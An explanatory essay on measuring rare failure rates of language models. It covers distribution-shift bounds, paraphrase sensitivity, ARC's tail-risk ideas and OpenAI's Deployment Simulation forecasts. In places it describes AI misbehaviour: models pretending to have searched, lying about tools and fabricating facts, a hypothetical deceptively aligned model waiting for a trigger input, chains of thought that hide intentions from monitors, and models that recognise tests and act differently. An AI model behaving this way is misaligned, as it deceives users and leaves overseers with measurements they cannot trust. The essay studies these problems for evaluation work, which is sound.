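$\chi^2$ is the squared relative change in each input's probability from evaluation to use, averaged over the evaluation distribution. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If half the test inputs are in English and half in French, but all the real users write in English, each English input is twice as common in use as in the evaluation, and the French inputs never appear in use. The relative changes are +100% and −100%, so $\chi^2 = 1$.

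This number limits how high the deployment rate can be. With $\pi(x)$ for the elicitation probability of input $x$, and all averages over the evaluation distribution,

$$p_{\text{dep}} = \mathbb{E}[w\,\pi] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\pi^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p_{\text{eval}}}$$

The equality is the importance-sampling identity again. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which limits the average of a product. In the last step, $w^2$ averages $1+\chi^2$ because $w$ averages 1, and $\pi^2$ is never larger than $\pi$ because $\pi$ lies between 0 and 1. For $p_{\text{eval}} = 10^{-6}$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the deployment rate can be at most about $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$.

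The deployment rate equals this bound only if every deployment input fails. Applying the same inequality to the deviations of $w$ and $\pi$ from their averages gives a tighter bound:

$$p_{\text{dep}} \le p_{\text{eval}} + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}$$

If each input either always fails or never does, the variance of $\pi$ is $p_{\text{eval}}(1-p_{\text{eval}})$, and the bound in the example drops to about $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$. The deployment rate reaches this bound when every failing input becomes about 1,001 times as common and every other input becomes slightly rarer. This is the earlier shift of 0.1% of the probability, spread over the failing inputs in proportion to their evaluation probabilities. The switch from two languages to one has the same $\chi^2$ but can at most double the failure rate, so $\chi^2$ gives an upper limit on the deployment rate but does not predict it.

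The table gives the highest possible deployment rate when each input always fails or never does:

| $\chi^2$ | $p_{\text{eval}} = 10^{-6}$ | $p_{\text{eval}} = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Because of the square root, making failures 1,000 times rarer in testing lowers the highest possible rate in use by a factor of only about 32.

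The variance of $\pi$ measures how unevenly the risk is spread over inputs. If every input is equally risky, the variance is zero and the mix of inputs doesn't affect the rate. If one input in 10,000 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail, the rate is $10^{-6}$, and a shift with $\chi^2 = 1$ can raise it only to about $10^{-4}$. A tester who has measured elicitation probabilities therefore has some idea of how sensitive the overall rate is to a change in inputs. But the tester can't estimate $\chi^2$ reliably, because it depends on inputs too rare to show up in samples. If users send even one input that the evaluation distribution never produces, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no bound.

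### Reweighting test results

A tester who knows $w(x)$ can multiply each failure in the test by its weight and average over all $n$ test inputs:

$$\hat p_{\text{dep}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F_i$$

As in any importance sampling, the estimate leaves out every kind of failing input that the test never draws. The test also has to be large enough to find the rest. If failing inputs are 1,001 times as common in use, a tester needs about ten million test inputs to see ten failures, whereas 10,000 real inputs would contain the same number. (Replaying real user conversations avoids much of this problem.)

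One way to check for missing kinds of input is to average the weights, which should give about 1. If the missing kinds make up 0.1% of real inputs, the expected average is 0.999. With 10,000 test inputs and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.01, which is too large to detect a gap of 0.001. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about four million test inputs. Yet if the AI failed on all of the missing 0.1%, a failure rate estimated at $10^{-6}$ would really be about $10^{-3}$.

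### Rewording the same request

Much smaller changes than a new kind of request can matter. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no tricks to get around a model's safeguards. (Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four requests, which concerned biosecurity.) They estimated the flagged rate for each paraphrase with their importance-sampling method, and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. Their examples include these two requests:

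| Topic and model | Original wording | Highest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over gender, Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Demeaning someone over gender, Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Demeaning someone over gender, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
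| Spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

In the first row, the paraphrase is 300 million times as likely as the original to produce a flagged answer. If one user in a thousand used the paraphrase and the rest used the original, the flagged rate for this request would be $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 300,000 times the rate if everyone used the original.

The table shows the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical one. If people used all 26 wordings of the request in the first row equally often, and only the worst one ever drew a flagged answer, the average rate would be about $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$. That is well below the worst wording's $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ but still far above the estimate for the original. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. This doesn't seem to be a big problem here, because Angell and colleagues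 also drew ordinary samples for the riskiest paraphrases, and the results agreed with their estimates.

The lowest estimates are much less certain, since brute force could not confirm rates near $10^{-12}$. If Phi-4's real flagged rate on the original wording were $10^{-6}$, the rate would rise by a factor of 2.5 instead of 300,000 when one user in a thousand switched to the paraphrase. The paraphrase would add $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ in either case, so the absolute increase is better supported than the ratio.

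### Forecasting the risk from unseen queries

Angell and colleagues then tested whether flagged rates on some queries could predict the worst rate among others. They pooled the 7,725 paraphrases and randomly put 30% in an evaluation set and 70% in a deployment set. Write $G(\tau)$ for the share of evaluation queries with a flagged rate of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is then

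$$1 - G(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of the evaluation queries exceed a threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set.

The random split makes this an easy test. On average, seven or eight of the 25 paraphrases of each request were in the evaluation set. The chance that a given request had none there is about one in 7,500, so there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests appeared in both sets. The deployment queries were therefore new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. A harder test would keep all 25 paraphrases of a request in the same set, so that the forecast had to cover requests that were not in the evaluation set.

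Even that test would draw both sets from one benchmark and one paraphrasing model. The formula assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. A random split guarantees this, as it did when Jones and colleagues divided the output of a single query generator. The data contain only 309 distinct requests. By the $3/n$ rule, even a random sample of that size could miss a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic. This sample is not random, because Angell and colleagues needed prompts that cause failures often enough to check the estimates by brute force. They acknowledge the limits of fixed datasets and suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating rates on those.

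### What a "five nines" failure rate refers to

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure rates this low in language models. They took nine word problems based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. Filling the blanks in different ways gave about 100,000 variants of each problem. Software can check the answers against known solutions, so judge error is close to zero and the choice of inputs is the main remaining source of doubt about the estimated rate.

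The input distribution is uniform over the variants of one problem, so every combination of names and numbers is equally likely. A failure means that the most common answer among several attempts, usually 16 or 24, is wrong or tied. Kim and colleagues found that a single value often accounted for most of a model's failures:

| Model | Value that causes most failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
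| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | one cup of water, in a recipe ratio | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7, as the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35, as an area in a problem about fruit | 81% |

Qwen, for example, tends to convert the cup into teaspoons when the problem doesn't call for it. Each row comes from a different word problem.

Kim and colleagues use this concentration to estimate failure rates with fewer samples. An iterative search learns which values cause failures, and they then sample those values more often and reweight the results. They also mix in some uniform draws so that every variant can still appear. In the best case, Gemini on the fruit problem, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. It saved few or no samples on another problem, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread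 more evenly.

Concentration also makes the measured rate more sensitive to the input distribution, because it raises the variance of the elicitation probabilities. Suppose a blank can take 20 values, the failure rate under uniform sampling is $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and one value causes 82% of the failures. The rate then depends on how often that value occurs:

| Share of problems with the troublesome value | Failure rate |
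|---|---|
| 0% | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 5% (uniform) | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 50% | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 100% | $4.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Real maths questions don't use all numbers equally often. A recipe probably calls for one cup of water more often than 17, and 1/2 is a more common fraction than 2/7. A tester who stored the sampled problems could reweight them to recalculate the failure rate for any other mix of the same values, but not for a different word problem.

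Comparisons between models also depend on the mix of inputs. On one problem with 16 attempts, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. If the models fail on different input values, a different mix could reverse this order.

For some pairs of model and problem, Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million draws. The upper limit of their 99% interval for the failure rate is then $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$, which meets the five-nines standard. But each of these results applies only to a single word problem with its names and numbers changed, answered by majority vote over many attempts. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so a chatbot that answers once could fail more often on the same inputs.

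On their project page, Kim and colleagues equate a benchmark score of 99.9% with 1,000 failures per million real-world queries. That holds only if real queries cause failures as often as benchmark questions do. In their paper, they similarly convert a safety violation rate of 0.0559%, for GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, to more than 500 failures per million queries. The rate would be about 0.6 per million if only one real query in a thousand were as risky as the benchmark items and the rest never caused a violation. It could also be far higher than 500 per million if users found inputs that the benchmark lacks.

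### Making the test distribution wider

A developer who doesn't know what inputs a model will receive can test it on a wider range. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC suggests adding random noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, their distribution approaches the uniform distribution over all possible inputs, which includes every input that could cause a catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that the catastrophic inputs this method produces may be highly unrealistic and may be only a small fraction of those that arise in practice.

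With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular input of 100 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-470}$ under the uniform distribution. A model that always failed on that input and never on any other would have an estimated failure rate of about $10^{-470}$, however often users sent it. ARC suggests that making catastrophes rarer on random inputs might still make them rarer in practice.

ARC's other suggestion is to have AI systems modify training inputs or write attacks from scratch. These inputs should be more realistic than those noise would produce. A system that turns random noise into attacks defines a distribution, even if none of its attacks has succeeded so far, so the developer can estimate the probability that the next attack causes a catastrophe without finding one that does. However, this estimate measures how well the attacker performs, while the $d_k$ in the mixture formula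 depend on users.

ARC also describes a case that neither suggestion covers. A deceptively aligned model might predict that it will receive a particular input in deployment that would be a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input or can't produce it, they can't tell whether the model will act on it. One of ARC's examples is a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will eventually solve. Matolcsi describes a version that he credits to Paul Christiano, in which the model behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random guess at one of the factors has less than a 1 in $10^{300}$ chance of being right. Once someone publishes the factors, anyone can put them in a prompt, and that input's share of deployment inputs rises from almost zero to whatever people choose to make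 it.

For such cases, ARC hopes to understand the input distribution well enough that the estimate includes any information the model has about its future inputs. This is close to ARC's older, still unsolved problem of getting a model to report the information it has.

### Learning the inputs from data

Nobody can work out from a model's internals how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so in the 2026 account, a member of ARC proposes learning the input distribution from samples. The developer would assume a family of possible distributions and use the samples to find the one that fits best. In the simplest example, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, and the samples are used only to estimate the centre.

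For example, suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the model fails on any input more than 4.75 above the true centre. The failure rate is then about $10^{-6}$. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the centre to within about 0.03 and the failure rate to within about 17%, even though the samples almost certainly contain no failures.

The accuracy comes from assuming a bell curve. If the inputs had the same centre and width but heavier tails (Student's $t$ with five degrees of freedom), the failure rate would be about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, some 800 times higher. A thousand samples would still contain no failures 43% of the time. The developer's choice of distribution family therefore matters more than the number of samples. According to the same account, ARC has spent very little time on this part of its plan.

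Dependence between rare conditions can distort an estimate, whether it arises inside the model or comes from the inputs. In Matolcsi's example, a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. The probability of all three together is $8 \times 10^{-12}$ if they are independent and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ if they always occur together. How often the properties occur together depends on the people who write prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

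This difficulty remains when a neural network generates the inputs. ARC's formal work, as set out in 2025, mostly assumes very simple inputs, such as uniformly random bits in the general statement of its goal and Gaussian noise in its results on random networks. Realistic text fits this framework if the network that turns noise into text counts as part of the system under study, but the result then applies only to text which that network writes. If the network produces the three properties together less often than they occur in real prompts, even a perfect calculation gives a rate that is too low. A generator trained on a million real prompts also can't learn how common something is if it appears in only one prompt in a billion.

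Matolcsi objects that this only moves the problem into the generator, which also learned from real data. One reply is that if developers can explain the model under test with little extra work, they can explain the generator the same way. Matolcsi agrees that this would keep the work manageable, but points out that it assumes a method for explaining networks trained on real data, which nobody has.

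He also doubts that anyone could design a generator to target rare failures. The designer would have to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and predict that the model might misbehave on some input in it without being able to identify any such input.

ARC holds that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model itself has learned about its inputs. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, because such a model would need to have learned something about when the opportunity will come. He expects it to be of little use for ordinary misbehaviour, because a model has probably not learned how often users will send the prompts that trigger it.

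## Estimating failure rates on realistic user traffic

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can use records of what people asked its current model to predict what they will ask the next one. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI released in June 2026, replays those conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on ChatGPT's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

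### How the simulation works

Suppose model $Y$ is in use and model $X$ is about to replace it. The developer takes five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
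4. Fix the instructions for a language-model grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and have it label every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After releasing $X$, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and compare the rates.

The flagged rate is $r(X \to Y)$ when $X$ answers prefixes from $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ when people use $X$ itself. The method uses $r(X \to Y)$ as the forecast of $r(X)$. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

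The developer doesn't need to reweight anything, because a random sample contains each kind of input in about the same proportion as people sent it to $Y$. A disguised request that makes up one message in 10,000 will appear about 20 times among 200,000 prefixes, even if no tester has thought of it.

### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 behaviours, of which eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. After GPT-5.4's release, the graders flagged these behaviours in its replies at rates ranging from 2.2 to 322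 per 100,000.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

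Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These cover nine of the 20 behaviours. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in real use, so the researchers converted the test results into estimates of real failure rates, using the relation between the two for three earlier models.

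### What the 92% and 54% refer to

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would increase or decrease 92% of the time (12 of 13 cases), against 54% (7 of 13) for standard tests. Each case is one kind of disallowed content in one change of model, and the 13 include only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four involve GPT-5.4.

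Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, 9 of 10 predictions from the simulation are correct, compared with 7 of 10 from the challenging prompts.

The simulation's successes on extremism are based on very few flags. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. Each simulation had about 200,000 replies, so the increase amounts to about one flag.

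When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The evidence favours the simulation, but less strongly than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

### How far off the rates were

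The paper measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half or double the real rate has an error of 2×. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of 1.5× "in aggregate", apparently over all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases). The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give about the same median. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

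| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. A median doesn't show the size of errors like this one, and the arithmetic mean of the 20 errors is 2.6×. All five errors above 2× were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

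OpenAI would also have had a median error of about 1.5× if it had simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The largest error would have been about 5× instead of the simulation's 21×. The registered statistical test likewise showed no advantage for the simulation over this assumption ($p = 0.66$).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, beating the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. However, the no-change forecast is off by at least 1.5 times on all 11 by definition, and a developer can't know before release which behaviours will be among them. A case like lying about tools is more persuasive, because the real rate tripled and the simulation predicted it almost exactly.

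The simulation gave a better estimate of the rate than the challenging prompts did for six of nine behaviours ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### Changed conversations, software and chance

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed between models, or because the simulation ran the model differently from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

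$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{software}}$$

If one factor is 2 and the other is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right by luck. In practice, the software factor caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how they sampled replies, which they have since fixed.

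Both factors also contain chance. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a standard approximation for the noise. If the simulation produces $k_{\text{sim}}$ flags and real use produces $k_{\text{use}}$, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{sim}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{use}}}$$

With ten flags on each side, even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by more than a factor of 2.1 about one time in ten. With 100 flags on each side, that factor drops to about 1.3.

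The same card reports how well a simulation of GPT-5.5 reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, where most errors were small enough to be chance, and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be chance. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To predict how GPT-5.6 would differ from GPT-5.5, it compared simulations of both models, so that any distortion from the simulation software that affects both equally cancels out.

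### The same grader labels the forecast and the outcome

The breakdown has no factor for grading errors because GPT-5 Thinking graders with the same instructions labelled both the simulated and real replies. As in comparisons between two models, sensitivity cancels from the ratio of the flagged rates if it is the same for both sets of replies, but the false-positive rate does not. A grader that caught one failure in five and raised no false alarms would make both rates five times too low, and the forecast would match the outcome as well as it would with a perfect grader.

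False alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-5}$ in the simulation and $10^{-4}$ in use, a tenfold error. If the detector catches a fraction $s = 0.8$ of failures and wrongly flags a fraction $f = 10^{-4}$ of non-failures, the flagged rates are $1.08 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, so the error appears to be only 1.7×.

The agreement between forecast and outcome is therefore evidence about the inputs and the software, but not about how often the model really fails. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates measure how often the fixed graders flag a failure, and that the graders may be imperfect, although OpenAI had validated them for earlier system cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviours and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

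The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a new model's chain of thought stopped revealing its intentions, the graders would miss more failures in both the simulation and real use, so measurements after release would still confirm the forecast.

If a monitor catches a smaller share of a new model's failures than of its predecessor's, the new model will look safer than it is by comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious misbehaviour (severity 3 or above), compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates could be equal if the monitor were slightly less than half as likely to catch Astra's failures as Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating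 information than earlier models' did. But the monitor also sees the model's actions, and OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning. The fall in flags probably reflects some real improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

### Replaying public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for each conversation, and the team compared the rates of flagged replies with those in real use.

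| Source of prefixes | Average error | Age of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | 1.75× | weeks to months |
| WildChat | 2.44× | about two to three years |

The averages cover the tracked behaviours across the three models. Because the models stayed the same, the averages come close to directly measuring the effect of a less suitable source of inputs, which increased error by about 40%. Part of that increase may be chance, since the WildChat sample was smaller, but the difference in forecast quality was statistically significant ($p = 0.00014$). WildChat data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

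Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the comparison to five models and 19 behaviours. They find that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. On WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although the original conversations predate that behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. They also report an average error of 3.6× for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. The two figures can't be the same kind of average, so a few extreme errors may account for the 37. Larger errors for agent behaviours are still plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two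 user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

For most of the 20 behaviours, old and somewhat unrepresentative WildChat conversations gave a rate of roughly the right size, although the mathematical bounds on shifts in inputs allow much larger errors. One likely reason the errors were smaller is that behaviours such as overstating certainty can happen on many kinds of ordinary requests, so the exact mix matters less. The result is little evidence about failures that occur only on one unusual kind of request, which WildChat might not contain.

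Williams and colleagues also used the WildChat data to test a forecast based on different information from the outcome. Because outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, one version of the forecast hid it from the grader. The average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, an increase that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer doesn't show the model's doubts.

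### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. With 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would produce 12,500 failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rarer behaviours by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, or by extrapolating as Jones and colleagues do. Both approaches still depend on the grader.

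The minimum detectable rate is higher when searching for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. The calculation rests on the assumption that the audit detects every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption is one case in which the audit detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common, in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

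The data exclude Temporary Chats, company accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and chats from people who don't let OpenAI use them to improve its models. The excluded conversations may fail more often than the rest, since someone who wants forbidden help might well prefer a Temporary Chat. If they made up 30% of traffic and failed three times as often, the overall rate would be $0.7 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$ times the measured one. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because it leaves out the same conversations.

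Each prefix also contains the old model's earlier replies. In real use, the new model would have written those replies, and the user might have responded differently. If a new model encouraged a user's delusions a little more with each reply, the simulation would show only one of its replies, after several from a more careful model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. The 2.5× limit on the conversation factor also supports this finding, because GPT-5.4's own prefixes contain its own earlier replies. But this evidence covers the 20 tracked behaviours, not failures that develop over a very long exchange.

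Tools are harder to reproduce because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a test with 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, a judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later system cards, the figure is 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. These results are encouraging, but small differences between real and simulated responses could still matter for a rare failure that depends on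 a particular error message.

Old conversations also can't include new uses, such as requests for a tool that didn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method will still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Traffic also changes without such a jump. For a typical behaviour, the flagged rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from long periods and now think that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

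### When a model recognises a test

Test inputs can also differ from real ones by looking like tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". It distorts a failure rate only if the model also behaves differently when it suspects a test. Write $a$ for the share of inputs that the model takes for tests, and $p_{\text{aware}}$ and $p_{\text{unaware}}$ for its failure rates on inputs that it does and doesn't take for tests. The rate on any set of inputs is then

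$$p = a\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 of the inputs it classifies as real use and never fails on inputs it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99.9% of test inputs, its measured failure rate is $10^{-7}$. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in real use is $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 950 times the measured rate. Reweighting the test inputs by topic wouldn't correct this, because the model's failure rate on the same topic differs between tests and real use.

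Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. They gave separate copies of the model the full record of each conversation or task and asked whether it was a test. They also used one monitor to search the original chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and another to search for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

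| Inputs | Classified as a test | States that it is a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The copies seem to have relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of their mistakes on real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

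Simulated traffic closely resembles real traffic because its prefixes come from real conversations. A model's output depends only on its input, so it can respond differently to a replay only if the input contains signs that it is one, and ordinary chats contain few. The challenging prompts also come from real conversations, but they forecast poorly because OpenAI selected them for being difficult.

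The first column of the table measures an ability that a model may have but not use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models, likewise distinguishes recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it.

Safety claims based on benchmarks may mislead unless they specify what was measured. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. According to OpenAI's monitors, such reasoning also affected GPT-5.2's decisions far more in tests for scheming and reward hacking than in simulated traffic.

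Measurements can underestimate a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows that the best way to ask a model whether it is being tested differs between model families, so a fixed set of questions can understate this ability. A model may also tell tests from real use without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models, and the classifier separated test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six.

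Models seem to recognise replays of agents' work as tests more easily than replays of chat. In the simulated coding tasks from the Astra system card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check would miss any suspicions the models did not write down.

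Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found stated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Given this awareness and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

More realistic software can't remove every clue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task itself. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test even if the details were convincing. Replaying recent traffic avoids that suspicion, but recent traffic contains few or no such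 tasks.

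## Combining the errors into one upper bound

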